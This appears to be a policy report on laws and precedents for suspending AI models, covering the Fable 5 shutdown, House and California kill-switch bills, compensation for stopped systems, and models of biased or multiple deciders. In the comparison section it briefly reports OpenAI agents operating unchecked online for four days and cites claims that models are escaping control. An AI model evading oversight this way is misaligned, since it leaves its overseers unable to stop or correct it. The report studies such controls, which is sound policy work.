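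Thierer told Reason that the power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which one federal judge found unlawful retaliation, makes this fear plausible. The House draft has more safeguards than the export rules, including a list of incidents, a requirement that the response be proportionate, and a report to Congress. But some of the listed incidents are minor, the officials the Secretary consults serve the same president, and no independent body has to confirm the facts. State officials have political interests as well. Newsom, whom CalMatters describes as widely expected to run for president, used his announcement to attack Trump's record on AI.

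Another objection is that no single switch exists for a law to require. A model may run on several companies' servers, and an agent's effects continue after the model stops. This is a good reason not to expect too much from a law, but a weaker reason not to require each company to be able to stop the part it runs. OpenAI built its control room only after it had been slow to stop a training run in September, and a legal duty might have made it build the room sooner.

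Thierer also warned that a federal standard could create a "false baseline of safety", because companies would meet the government's requirements and then stop competing to be safer. Detailed rules about how models must behave could have this effect. A duty to have a working shutdown mechanism is less likely to, because meeting it doesn't show customers that a model is safe. Reason compares the bill with the years of approvals that held back commercial drones in the United States, but the bill requires no approval before a company launches a model.

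Some of the bill's supporters expect it to help American companies. One argued in a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will "ship faster" and win customers in higher-stakes markets. A bank, for example, may well prefer an agent it can stop. But if customers want this feature, developers already have a reason to build it. The better argument for a law concerns third parties such as Hugging Face, which had no contract that let it demand a shutdown mechanism from OpenAI.

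TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the issue of how stopping a model affects the businesses that rely on it. The House draft requires the AI company to notify them only where practicable, and only after the order. CISA could do more for them by requiring developers to keep an earlier version ready to run. This would limit the disruption from stopping a bad update, but it would not help if the earlier version had the same fault.

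### State and federal law

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a California order to shut down a model would cut off users in Ohio and Italy unless it covered only California. Federal agencies might also be using the model, under contracts that follow Trump's June memorandum and forbid the developer to disable it without the government's approval. The developer might have to choose between breaking a federal contract and disobeying the state. It would have a strong argument for keeping the federal service running, because under the US Constitution states cannot regulate the federal government's own operations. A state law could avoid the conflict by exempting federal systems, but the copies left running might be the ones whose failure would do the most harm.

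Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict or when Congress says so. Lieu's draft overrides state public-records laws for the information that DHS collects, but it has no general clause overriding state AI laws. California could therefore have its own shutdown power, and a developer might receive an order from either government. Having two authorities would reduce the risk that a needed shutdown is missed, but it would also make an unneeded shutdown more likely.

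A different federal bill poses a greater threat to California's plan. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as Lieu's bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas don't include shutdown orders, but if California couldn't require audits or reports, it would have much less evidence on which to base an order.

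Trahan has since moved towards California's position. The proposal she summarised on 19 November would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rules and override weaker ones. A week later, Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not released any bill text. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stopped states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones, but he also accepts that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress sets a reasonable standard.

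### Where the bills stand

In late November H.R. 9917 was with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass it in the session between the November elections and 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends. If it doesn't, he will have to introduce the bill again. Its prospects may improve in the next Congress, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, making him their fourth-ranking member.

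Moran introduced a separate bill in June that would make developers report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Related measures include a proposal by Representative Thomas Kean Jr. in the House and S. 5417 in the Senate. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Bureau of AI reports that the act would let the government stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That wording could cover a threat before anyone is hurt, which Lieu's list of past incidents does not.

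California's report has no legal force. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom as governor in January, has said he will work with them to turn the recommendations into law.

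## Who pays when a relied-on system is stopped

When somebody suspends an AI system, its users bear the cost unless a contract, an insurance policy or a law shifts it to someone else. Users bore almost all of it in June 2026, when Fable 5 was offline for 18 full days, from 13 to 30 June. Anthropic refunded some subscribers, and there is no report of the US government paying anyone. In earlier suspensions involving aircraft, farm animals and medicines, sometimes the manufacturer paid, sometimes the taxpayer and sometimes the suspended business.

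### What customers lost in June

Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which they had been using a few days earlier. Their loss was the difference in value between the two models plus the cost of switching, which is much less than they would have lost without any AI.

Switching to another model took companies some work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, advised companies to find every internal tool, sales platform and agent that could send requests to Fable 5. Some companies had set their software to adopt the newest model automatically and might have been using Fable 5 without anyone choosing it. Before switching, a company might also have to check its promises to customers, data-handling rules and industry regulations.

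Legion LegalTech, the legal software company that sued over the order, gave the most detailed public account of the damage. It said it had "lost the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously" and that each further day sidelined its engineers, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reported that the company also told the court that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained".

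Legion probably overstated its losses. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and Legion had a working product before its release. Its competitors lost the model on the same evening, so Legion could have lost ground only to companies that used another developer's best model. The claim about its engineers is easier to believe, because they may have started rebuilding the product around Fable 5. The reports of Legion's suit mention no claim for money. Legion dropped the case after Commerce withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so no court will test its figures.

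Some losses continued after 1 July. Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got it back slightly later than Anthropic's direct customers, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. BridgeMind, a benchmarking group, blamed the new classifier for a fall in the model's debugging score from 86.2 to 25.9, IBTimes UK reported in *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. Nobody has verified that result, and the size of the fall may reflect how often BridgeMind's tasks triggered the classifier more than the effect on customers' normal work.

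### What Anthropic gave back

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic apologised to its customers but did not mention refunds. It later offered some subscribers refunds in proportion to the time left on their plans. The Vietnamese report *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* (VTC News) says that only people who had bought or upgraded a plan between 9 and 14 June qualified. Many had hurried to upgrade because their plans were due to include Fable 5 for only two weeks. Eligible subscribers had until 20 June to cancel, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), which relied on a Forbes report.

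Cancelling meant giving up the paid plan. That suited someone who had subscribed only to try Fable 5, but not a small business that still needed Claude for other work. Some American users also complained that they received nothing despite cancelling in time.

Recent subscribers in the EU did better because EU consumer law normally lets people cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. Anthropic offers refunds within that period in the wider European Economic Area and the UK, minus an amount for what the customer has used. This right does not depend on the shutdown, so a French customer who had subscribed in April had no better claim than an American.

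Subscribers also later regained some of the lost access. Anthropic had promised to include Fable 5 in paid plans until 22 June, so the shutdown removed 10 of the 14 days. When the model returned, subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it at no extra charge. Anthropic first set this to end on 7 July, then extended it to 12 July and then to 19 July, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Extends Claude Fable 5 Access To July 19 Amid User Backlash* (2026). Subscribers ended up with more days of access than Anthropic had promised, but with a tighter limit on most of them.

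Anthropic did not present the extensions as compensation, and they may have had more to do with competition from OpenAI's new models. The same is true of a $100 credit that some subscribers received in July. The credit came as cheaper plans lost included access, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*.

Businesses that used the API paid per request, so they paid nothing for Fable 5 while it was offline and had no subscription fee to reclaim. Any losses they suffered were in their own business, and their contracts made those losses very hard to recover.

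### What the developers' contracts say

Anthropic's standard business terms allow it to suspend a customer's service if the law forbids Anthropic to provide it, if providing it would become materially more expensive, or if one of Anthropic's own suppliers cuts Anthropic off. In each case Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's losses, according to the text reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms.

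The part about cost mattered in June. Commerce had forbidden Anthropic to serve foreigners, but the law did not clearly prohibit it from serving a Texas company with only American staff. That company could have argued that Anthropic had no right to suspend its account. Anthropic could have answered that it would have had to check every user's nationality, which would have been expensive.

Even a customer that won this argument would have recovered little. Another clause excludes claims for lost profits and for the price of a substitute service, and limits any remaining liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months (ConductAtlas quotes the wording). Suppose a company spends $2,000 a month on Claude and loses $9,000 in profit during a suspension. The limit would be $24,000, but the company could not recover any of the $9,000 because the contract excludes lost profits.

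Other developers' terms are similar. OpenAI's business terms exclude both sides' liability for indirect losses, and ConductAtlas summarises OpenAI's liability limit as the greater of 12 months' payments or $100. Cohere, a Canadian developer, also limits its liability to 12 months' fees. Anthropic limits its liability to individual consumers to the greater of six months' payments or $100.

Developers have a reasonable case for these limits. A subscriber paying $20 a month might use Claude to prepare a bid for a $10 million contract, and Anthropic has no way of knowing this or charging for the risk. If developers had to cover every customer's lost business, they would raise prices for everyone, including customers who would lose nothing in a shutdown.

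Large customers can negotiate better terms. They often have a service-level agreement, in which the provider promises that the service will work for, say, 99.9 per cent of each month and discounts later bills if it doesn't. Tech Jacks Solutions warned that these agreements typically don't cover a suspension ordered by a government. Where they do, the discount is a share of the fee and may be far smaller than the customer's loss.

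A contract's limit on damages may not protect a supplier that has behaved very badly. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over the faulty update of July 2024, which it said had cost it more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited its liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness, which could allow it to recover more than the limit. A Fable 5 customer would have had a much weaker case, because Anthropic stopped the model to obey an official order.

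Customers in Europe may have somewhat more protection. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK contract with an Irish subsidiary. British law lets judges ignore some unreasonable exclusions of liability in a supplier's standard terms, though they would probably find it reasonable for a company to refuse liability for obeying the law.

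### What insurance covers

Business-interruption insurance replaces income a company loses when it can't operate. It is usually part of a property policy and pays only if "direct physical loss or damage", such as a fire, causes the interruption. Losing access to a hosted model damages nothing at the customer's premises. Many policies also cover closures by "civil authority", but generally only when officials block access to the premises because of physical damage nearby.

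After the Covid-19 closures, most American courts rejected claims under these policies from restaurants and shops because the virus had not physically damaged their buildings. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch* (2021), the UK Supreme Court largely sided with policyholders, whose policies covered disease near the premises or restrictions by public authorities. The outcomes depended mainly on the wording of the policies, and ordinary policies don't cover the suspension of an AI model.

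Cyber insurance is a closer fit because it often covers income lost when hackers or a technical failure bring down the policyholder's computers. Some policies extend this to an outage at a supplier, usually after a waiting period of several hours. But in June Anthropic switched the model off on purpose, not because its systems had failed, and many cyber policies exclude losses from government orders.

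Insurers could sell cover for such orders, but the risk is awkward for them because an order against a popular model would produce thousands of claims on the same day. Fires happen at different times, so premiums from thousands of policyholders can pay for the few who have one each year. After the CrowdStrike failure, the insurance company Parametrix estimated that large American companies had lost $5.4 billion and had insurance for only 10 to 20 per cent of it, even though cyber policies are meant to cover that kind of technical fault.

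### Boeing and the airlines

Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software had pushed the plane's nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration let the plane fly again in the United States in November 2020.

Boeing bore much of the airlines' losses from the grounding of the 737 MAX. By January 2020 it had set aside $8.3 billion for cash payments, discounts and other concessions to them. A year later it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about the plane's software. Of this, $1.77 billion was for airlines, $500 million was for the families of people killed in the crashes, and the rest was a penalty.

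Boeing compensated the airlines partly because its own design had caused the grounding. The airlines also had leverage because they had thousands of MAX jets on order and could buy from Airbus instead. Southwest Airlines estimated that the grounding had cut its 2019 operating income by about $830 million. In December 2019 it settled part of its claim against Boeing and passed $125 million on to its employees. The Southwest pilots' union sued Boeing separately for more than $100 million in lost pay, and the case was still in court years later.

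If a developer's own fault led to a suspension, customers might be able to negotiate in the same way. A bank that spends millions of dollars a year on a model could threaten to move to a competitor and might get a discount. The law firm in the earlier example lacks that leverage and would probably get only what its contract promised. Anthropic's customers also couldn't point to an admitted fault, because the company maintained that its safeguards had worked.

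### Denmark and the mink farmers

On 4 November 2020 the Danish government announced that farmers had to kill all the country's mink, about 15 million animals, because a mutated form of the coronavirus had spread from mink to people. Existing law let officials order culls only on infected farms and those nearby. The government soon admitted that it had no authority to order the killing of healthy herds elsewhere, and the agriculture minister resigned. By then farmers had killed most of the animals. In December parliament passed a law that temporarily banned mink farming.

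In January 2021 the Danish government and other parties agreed on a compensation package of up to 18.8 billion kroner, about $3 billion. It covered the mink, the value of farms that would close and the income farmers would have earned in later years. Some businesses that depended on the farms, such as feed suppliers, could also claim.

Farmers did not have to prove that officials had acted wrongly. The compensation package followed the principles of expropriation, the compulsory taking of property by the state. The Danish constitution requires full compensation for this because one owner loses property for everybody's benefit. The lack of legal authority for some of the culling made it politically harder to offer less, but owners of lawfully culled herds also had a claim.

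Officials could stop an AI model for a similar purpose, to prevent attacks on people who had never used it. But the mink cull destroyed an industry, while customers of Fable 5 could return to their work in July. The Danish approach is also slow, because commissions had to value each farm and were still doing so several years later.

### Artegodan and the European Commission

Artegodan, a German company, sold an appetite suppressant containing amfepramone. In March 2000 the European Commission told member states to withdraw such medicines because experts no longer considered them effective enough. Artegodan challenged the decision and won in 2002, when the EU's lower court held that the Commission had lacked the power to make it. The court also found that the Commission had no new scientific data about the medicine, only a stricter view of what counted as effective. The Court of Justice upheld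 the result in 2003.

Artegodan then claimed about €1.4 million in damages. The General Court refused in 2010, and the Court of Justice rejected the company's appeal in 2012. To get damages from an EU institution, a company must show a "sufficiently serious" breach of a rule meant to protect companies like it. The Commission had breached the rules dividing powers between itself and member states, but those rules are not meant to protect companies. It had also broken the rule on when a medicine could be withdrawn, which did protect Artegodan, but the judges considered that mistake excusable because the law was complex and had no clear precedent.

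The judges did not want officials to hesitate over public health for fear of paying for every error. As a result, a company that had been right about the law had to bear its own losses. A developer would probably also struggle to get compensation if the Commission made a reasonable mistake in withdrawing a model under the AI Act, because the first cases under a new law will have few precedents.

### When the US government must pay

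The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. A rule that restricts how an owner uses property can also be a taking if the restriction is severe enough. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that a government must pay for a taking even if it was temporary. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), it held that the government must normally compensate a landowner when a rule removes all economic use of the land.

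Landowners around Lake Tahoe combined these rulings after a planning agency stopped most building there for 32 months while it worked out how to protect the lake. They argued that they had lost all use of their land for that time and that the agency owed them compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a judge can't treat 32 months as a separate piece of property, because the land's value recovers when the ban ends. He added that if the government had to pay for every delay, ordinary procedures would become too expensive or officials would rush them.

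A temporary ban can be a taking. Judges weigh how much the owner lost, whether the owner invested with a reasonable expectation of using the property, and what kind of action the government took. Stevens suggested that bans on building lasting more than a year deserve special scepticism.

Anthropic would have a weak claim under this test. It lost 18 days' sales of one new model and kept selling the others, and the order's stated purpose was to prevent harm. Its best argument would be that it had invested heavily in the model at a time when the government had never used export controls this way.

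Customers would have an even weaker claim to compensation because of *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy steel cheaply, but during the First World War the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but not Omnia's contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. Legion's position was similar, since Commerce addressed its order to Anthropic and disrupted Legion's contract only indirectly.

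Suing the US government for negligence would also probably fail. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue it for some wrongs, but not over officials' policy judgments, or over careful enforcement of a regulation that turns out to be invalid. In 1989 the Food and Drug Administration found cyanide in two Chilean grapes and kept Chilean fruit off the American market for several days. Growers and importers claimed large losses and said the agency's laboratory work had been careless. A federal appeals court rejected their case in 1995 because keeping the fruit out was a policy judgment.

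A US company that lost business because of a mistaken order would usually have to get the order cancelled quickly, since it could not expect damages later.

### A $90 million loss under each set of rules

If officials suspend an AI model for 18 days and 10,000 firms each lose $500 a day, each firm loses $9,000 and together they lose $90 million. These figures are invented, as are the shares of firms with insurance and of losses covered in a settlement.

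| Rules that apply | What the firms get back | Who pays | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's standard terms | $0 | Nobody | The contract allows the suspension and excludes lost profits |
| Ordinary business-interruption policy | $0 | Nobody | There is no physical damage |
| Cyber policy that covers government orders | $13 million | Insurers | One firm in five has a policy and bears the first $2,500 itself |
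| Settlement like Boeing's | $45 million | The developer | The developer's fault caused the stop, and it agrees to cover half |
| Compensation like Denmark's | $90 million | Taxpayers | The state covers the whole loss |
| EU damages, as in *Artegodan* | $0 | Nobody | The order was unlawful, but the mistake was excusable |
| US takings law after *Tahoe-Sierra* | $0 | Nobody | The ban was short and the firms lost only a service |

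The firms would also wait very different lengths of time to be paid. Insurers might pay within months, but a Danish-style valuation could take years, and Artegodan's case ended 12 years after the withdrawal. Money that arrives three years later is little help to a small firm that can't pay its rent in July.

### How compensation changes preparation

Users who bear their own losses have a reason to prepare. Steptoe drew the "obvious lesson" from June that firms should not let anything critical depend on a single model. Some users will also press officials and developers not to stop a system, even when stopping it is needed to protect other people.

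Compensation gives firms less reason to prepare. Suppose an 18-day suspension would cost each of the 10,000 firms $9,000, and keeping a tested spare model for $1,500 a year would prevent the whole loss. If the chance of such a suspension is 20 per cent a year, each firm's expected loss is $1,800 a year and the spare is worth buying. If the state promises to repay half of any loss, the firm's expected loss falls to $900 and it won't buy the spare. Spares for all the firms would have cost $15 million a year. Without them, the expected loss is $18 million a year, shared equally between the firms and taxpayers.

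Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed in 1984 that the same problem arises with land. Full compensation can lead owners to build too much on land that the state may later need, because they don't bear the risk of losing the buildings. The effect would be worse for AI, because a shutdown does more damage when firms have no spares, which raises *C* in the earlier rule.

### What livestock disease shows about reporting

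Governments have paid farmers for diseased animals for more than a century, so they have much more experience with the incentives that compensation creates than anyone has with AI. A farmer is often the first to notice a sick animal, just as a hospital or bank may be the first to notice a faulty model. Reporting the disease usually means losing the herd, so a farmer who expects no compensation may keep quiet or sell the animal.

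Fred Kuchler and Shannon Hamm studied US payments made between 1952 and 1992 for sheep with scrapie, a fatal brain disease. When the payment rose relative to the market price of sheep, farmers handed over many more infected animals. But the programme did not eradicate scrapie in those 40 years, and high payments may also have given farmers less reason to keep the disease out.

In 1988, Britain began paying farmers half the value of cattle with BSE (mad cow disease). Critics said this encouraged farmers to sell sick cows for food, and in 1990 the government began paying the full value. How many farmers had concealed cases is disputed.

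Benjamin Graming, Richard Horan and Christopher Wolf argued in 2009 that governments need separate tools for prevention and reporting, because a payment high enough to make farmers report disease may be too high to make them careful. The government may also have to penalise concealment or make payment depend on precautions. Some countries have done this. The Netherlands pays the full value of animals that are healthy when officials cull the herd, half for sick animals and nothing for dead ones, so a farmer who waits loses money every day. The United States pays larger poultry farms for birds killed because of bird flu only if they have a plan for keeping disease out. It tightened the rules in 2024, after finding that dozens of commercial farms had been infected more than once since 2022.

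The comparison with AI has limits. A farmer who reports a disease loses a herd, while a bank that reports a faulty model may lose only one of many tools. The bank may also worry more about lawsuits or embarrassment than about the cost of the interruption, and compensation would do little to ease those worries. But a payment could follow the Dutch pattern, covering most of the loss for firms that report a fault promptly and less for firms that wait. It could also be limited to firms that had tested a fallback, so that it does not reward those that never prepared.

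### When the decider has to pay

A state that pays for the losses a suspension causes has a reason to keep it short. In the example, each day costs the firms $5 million, and if the Commerce Department had owed that money, it would have had to justify every extra day to whoever controlled its budget. At present an official can order a shutdown without counting the users' losses, much as Italy's data-protection authority did with ChatGPT.

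A government that has to pay compensation may wait too long to stop a system, because the payment is certain and due soon, while the harm prevented may never be visible. The Danish government did not hesitate to order the cull of the country's farmed mink in 2020, even though it had no legal authority to do so and would owe billions of kroner. But it believed that a mutated virus in the mink might weaken vaccines, and a cautious government would probably have done the same. Compensation is more likely to cause delay when the danger is uncertain and the money comes from a small agency's budget.

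If a developer owed its customers compensation whenever it suspended a model, it would have a reason to leave a suspect model running. The day before the US grounded the 737 MAX, Boeing's chief executive telephoned President Trump to say that the plane was safe. Boeing had many reasons to defend the plane, and the prospect of paying airlines was one more. Making the developer liable for the fault itself would be better, because it would then gain nothing by waiting for an official to order the stop. Customers would have to prove the fault, though, which is hard when only the developer can inspect the model.

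An industry fund would avoid some of these problems. In the Netherlands, farmers pay levies into an animal health fund that helps cover the cost of outbreaks. AI developers could pay into a similar fund in proportion to their sales. The fund could give each eligible firm a fixed daily sum without first deciding who was at fault. The sum would be too small for some firms and too large for others, but firms could receive it while the system was still offline.

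## How the cases differ on conflict of interest, speed and legitimacy

The people who decide to suspend an AI system usually bear only some of the consequences, and their share affects how soon they act. They also differ in how fast they can act, where their authority comes from and who can overrule them.

### The deciders compared

The last two rows of the table describe a power that nobody has used yet and one that exists only in a bill.

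| Decider | What it stands to gain or lose | Warning to stop | Stop to restart | Source of authority | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September training pause | Fewer accidents, but lost research time and ground to competitors | About two and a half hours | 11 days | Ownership | A committee of its own board |
| Pentagon, removal of Claude | Freedom from a supplier's limits, but loss of a working tool in wartime | 220 days from the announcement | No restart | Contract and two procurement laws | Two federal courts |
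| US Commerce Department, Fable 5 | Blame for an attack, but almost none of the users' losses | About a day | 14 days for listed organisations, 19 for the public | Export-control law, disputed | The department itself, and courts on narrow grounds |
| Italy's Garante, ChatGPT | Better privacy, and none of the users' losses | 11 days from the data leak | 28 days | GDPR | Its board within a month, then courts |
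| California DMV, Cruise | Blame for another collision, with few passengers to inconvenience | 22 days from the collision | No restart | Vehicle permits | A hearing at the DMV, then courts |
| Court in The Hague, SyRI | Nothing directly | About two years from the lawsuit | No restart | European Convention on Human Rights | Higher courts |
| European Commission, any general-purpose model | Fewer harms, but trouble with European firms that use the model | No limit, normally at least 10 working days | No limit | AI Act | EU courts |
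| US Homeland Security Secretary, under the House draft | Blame after an incident, but few of the users' losses | No limit | No limit | The bill, if it passes | The Secretary within five days, then a federal appeals court |

The times are only roughly comparable because each count starts from a different event: an automated alert for OpenAI, a data leak for the Garante and Hegseth's own announcement for the Pentagon. The delays also had different causes. The DMV waited 11 days for the full video of the collision, then took another 11 to act. The Pentagon decided quickly but needed seven months to move its work off Claude. OpenAI controls its own servers, yet in July its agents operated unchecked on the internet for four days, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026).

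A fast decision can still be reviewed afterwards. The Garante's board had to confirm its president's order, but nobody else had to confirm Commerce's order. A later review would not have delayed the June shutdown.

OpenAI's goal for severe problems is a shutdown that needs no human, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Automation would save the half-hour that staff now have to check an alarm, and it would remove the chance for someone who wants the run to finish to persuade colleagues to wait.

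### Authority borrowed from other laws

Commerce used an export law to stop Fable 5, the Garante used a personal data law to stop ChatGPT, and the Pentagon used laws about unsafe suppliers. None of these laws sets out how to weigh the danger of an AI system against the needs of its users. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's similar complaint about the June order, that the government has enormous power over the most advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it or by what standard.

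Courts can also reject an official's attempt to stretch an old law. Legion LegalTech's case relied partly on the "major questions" doctrine, under which US judges expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. War on the Rocks noted that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against the administration's emergency tariffs. Legion dropped its case before any judge could rule on whether the doctrine applied.

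Britain could face the same problem. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out that the Export Control Act 2002 doesn't mention AI but covers "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses and could include an AI model. Ministers could use the Act to cut off foreign users, but it would not directly stop a British company from using British technology at home, so it would be a poor tool against a model that was dangerous everywhere.

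The DMV's authority was much clearer. Cruise had applied for its permits knowing that the department could take them away. Customers similarly accept a developer's right to suspend a model when they agree to its terms, but the people a model might harm have often made no such agreement. OpenAI was entitled to stop its agents because it owned them, but that ownership gave Hugging Face no right to insist that it do so.

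### How a conflict of interest moves the stopping point

The earlier rule for suspending a system, *p* × *H* > *C*, assumed a decider who cares equally about everyone's losses. The effect of a conflict of interest is easier to see if *C* counts only the losses from stopping a system that was in fact safe. *H* is then the harm from failing to stop an unsafe system, minus what users would have lost from stopping it.

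Stopping the system has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, because it is a mistake only if the system is safe. Leaving it on has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Society should therefore stop once

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If an unneeded stop costs $10 million and a missed one costs $90 million, the threshold is 10 per cent.

Now suppose that the decider bears only a share *s* of the cost of an unneeded stop and a share *m* of the cost of a missed one. A decider who looks only at its own losses stops once

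*p* > *sC* / (*sC* + *mH*).

| Decider (invented shares) | *s* | *m* | Stops when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Developer | 1 | 0.2 | About 36% |
| Official | 0.1 | 1 | About 1% |

The developer loses sales whenever it stops the system, while outsiders suffer most of the harm if it doesn't. The official is blamed for an attack but is little affected by users' losses. Only the ratio of *s*, the decider's share of the loss from an unneeded stop, to *m*, its share of the harm from a missed one, matters. A developer that bore half the loss and a tenth of the harm would therefore also wait until there was a 36 per cent chance that a stop was needed.

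The developer's bias is more costly than the official's here because *H* is nine times *C*. At a 5 per cent probability of danger, the official stops the system at an expected cost of $9.5 million, compared with $4.5 million for leaving it on. At 30 per cent, the developer leaves it on at an expected cost of $27 million, compared with $7 million for stopping it. If *H* and *C* were equal, society should wait until the probability reached 50 per cent before stopping the system, and an official who stopped it at 9 per cent would do far more damage.

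The Pentagon case gives the best comparison, because Hegseth decided for two groups on the same day. He gave his own department, which needed Claude in a war, six months to move off it. His ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic allowed no transition, though the Pentagon soon narrowed the ban. OpenAI was ready to pause training but not ChatGPT, which also fits the formula. Both decisions can be explained innocently, so neither proves bias.

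Public opinion raises an elected official's *m*. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll taken after the summer's incidents in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. A politician who reads that poll will expect more blame for a missed stop than for an unneeded one.

Liability and compensation affect the same two numbers. A developer that bore half the harm would stop the system at about 18 per cent instead of 36, and an official whose budget bore half the users' losses would stop it at about 5 per cent instead of 1.

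A narrower stop also helps because it reduces *C*. Axios reported that Salesforce, a business software company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a customer's whole account. If halting one agent costs $2 million instead of $10 million and prevents the same harm, the biased developer acts at 10 per cent, while society should act at about 2 per cent. The developer is still too slow, but much less harm happens while it waits.

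### Several deciders instead of one

Another way to deal with biased or mistaken deciders is to have more of them, though the result depends on how many must agree. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) began this kind of analysis in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, using deciders who sometimes reject good projects or accept bad ones. They compared a hierarchy, where every level must approve a project, with a polyarchy, where any one decider can approve it. A hierarchy rejects more good projects, and a polyarchy accepts more bad ones. If the project is keeping an AI system running, several bodies that can each stop it form a hierarchy, because the system runs only while they all allow it.

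Suppose three deciders each stop a safe system 5 per cent of the time and leave a dangerous one running 30 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If any one of them can stop a system alone, a safe system keeps running only when all three judge correctly, which happens 85.7 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). A dangerous one keeps running only when all three miss the danger, which happens 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

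The last two columns count the cost of mistakes over 1,000 alarms, with an unneeded stop costing 1 and a missed stop costing 9.

| Rule | Safe system stopped | Dangerous system left on | Cost if 100 alarms are real | Cost if 10 alarms are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decider alone | 5% | 30% | 315 | 77 |
| Any one of three can stop | 14.3% | 2.7% | 153 | 144 |
| Two of three must agree | 0.7% | 21.6% | 201 | 27 |
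| All three must agree | About 0.01% | 65.7% | 591 | 59 |

Requiring two of three deciders to agree leads to fewer mistakes of both kinds than relying on one. Whether it is better than letting any one of them stop the system depends on how often alarms are real. With these figures, the two rules do equally well when about 7 per cent of alarms are real, and the any-one rule does better above that. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out more generally how many members of a committee should have to agree, including the cost of each extra evaluation.

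If both the House bill and California's proposal became law, the any-one rule would apply, because a developer, the Homeland Security Secretary and the state could each stop a model. The two officials the Secretary must consult would have no veto, so the three would count as one decider.

These gains depend on the deciders making separate mistakes, and deciders who work from the same information often make the same one. If the three read a single report and reach the same conclusion in half of all cases, the any-one rule misses about 16 per cent of dangerous systems instead of 2.7 per cent, and the two-of-three rule stops 2.9 per cent of safe systems instead of 0.7 per cent. If they always relied on the same report, three deciders would be no better than one.

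The parties in these cases often rely on the same information. In June, Amazon's report raised concern at the White House and the Commerce Department, and Moussouris read the same report before she criticised the order. Outside bodies usually learn about OpenAI's unreleased models from OpenAI, so if its monitors miss a fault, everyone else probably will too.

Deciders may also try less hard when they know others are checking. If each of the three missed half of all dangerous systems as a result, the any-one rule would miss 12.5 per cent.

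### What economists say about closing banks

Economists have studied a similar choice in banking, where several agencies may have a say in whether a failing bank stays open. The central bank can lend to the bank if it runs short of cash, a supervisor inspects its books, and a deposit insurer repays customers if it fails. Each can lose money or reputation in different ways if the bank closes.

Rafael Repullo showed in a 2000 model that who should decide whether a bank stays open can depend on the size of the emergency loan it needs. When the loan is small, the central bank has little money at risk, so it is more willing than the deposit insurer to keep the bank open, and its decision is closer to what society needs. When the loan is large, the central bank has more to lose and becomes too strict, so the insurer should decide.

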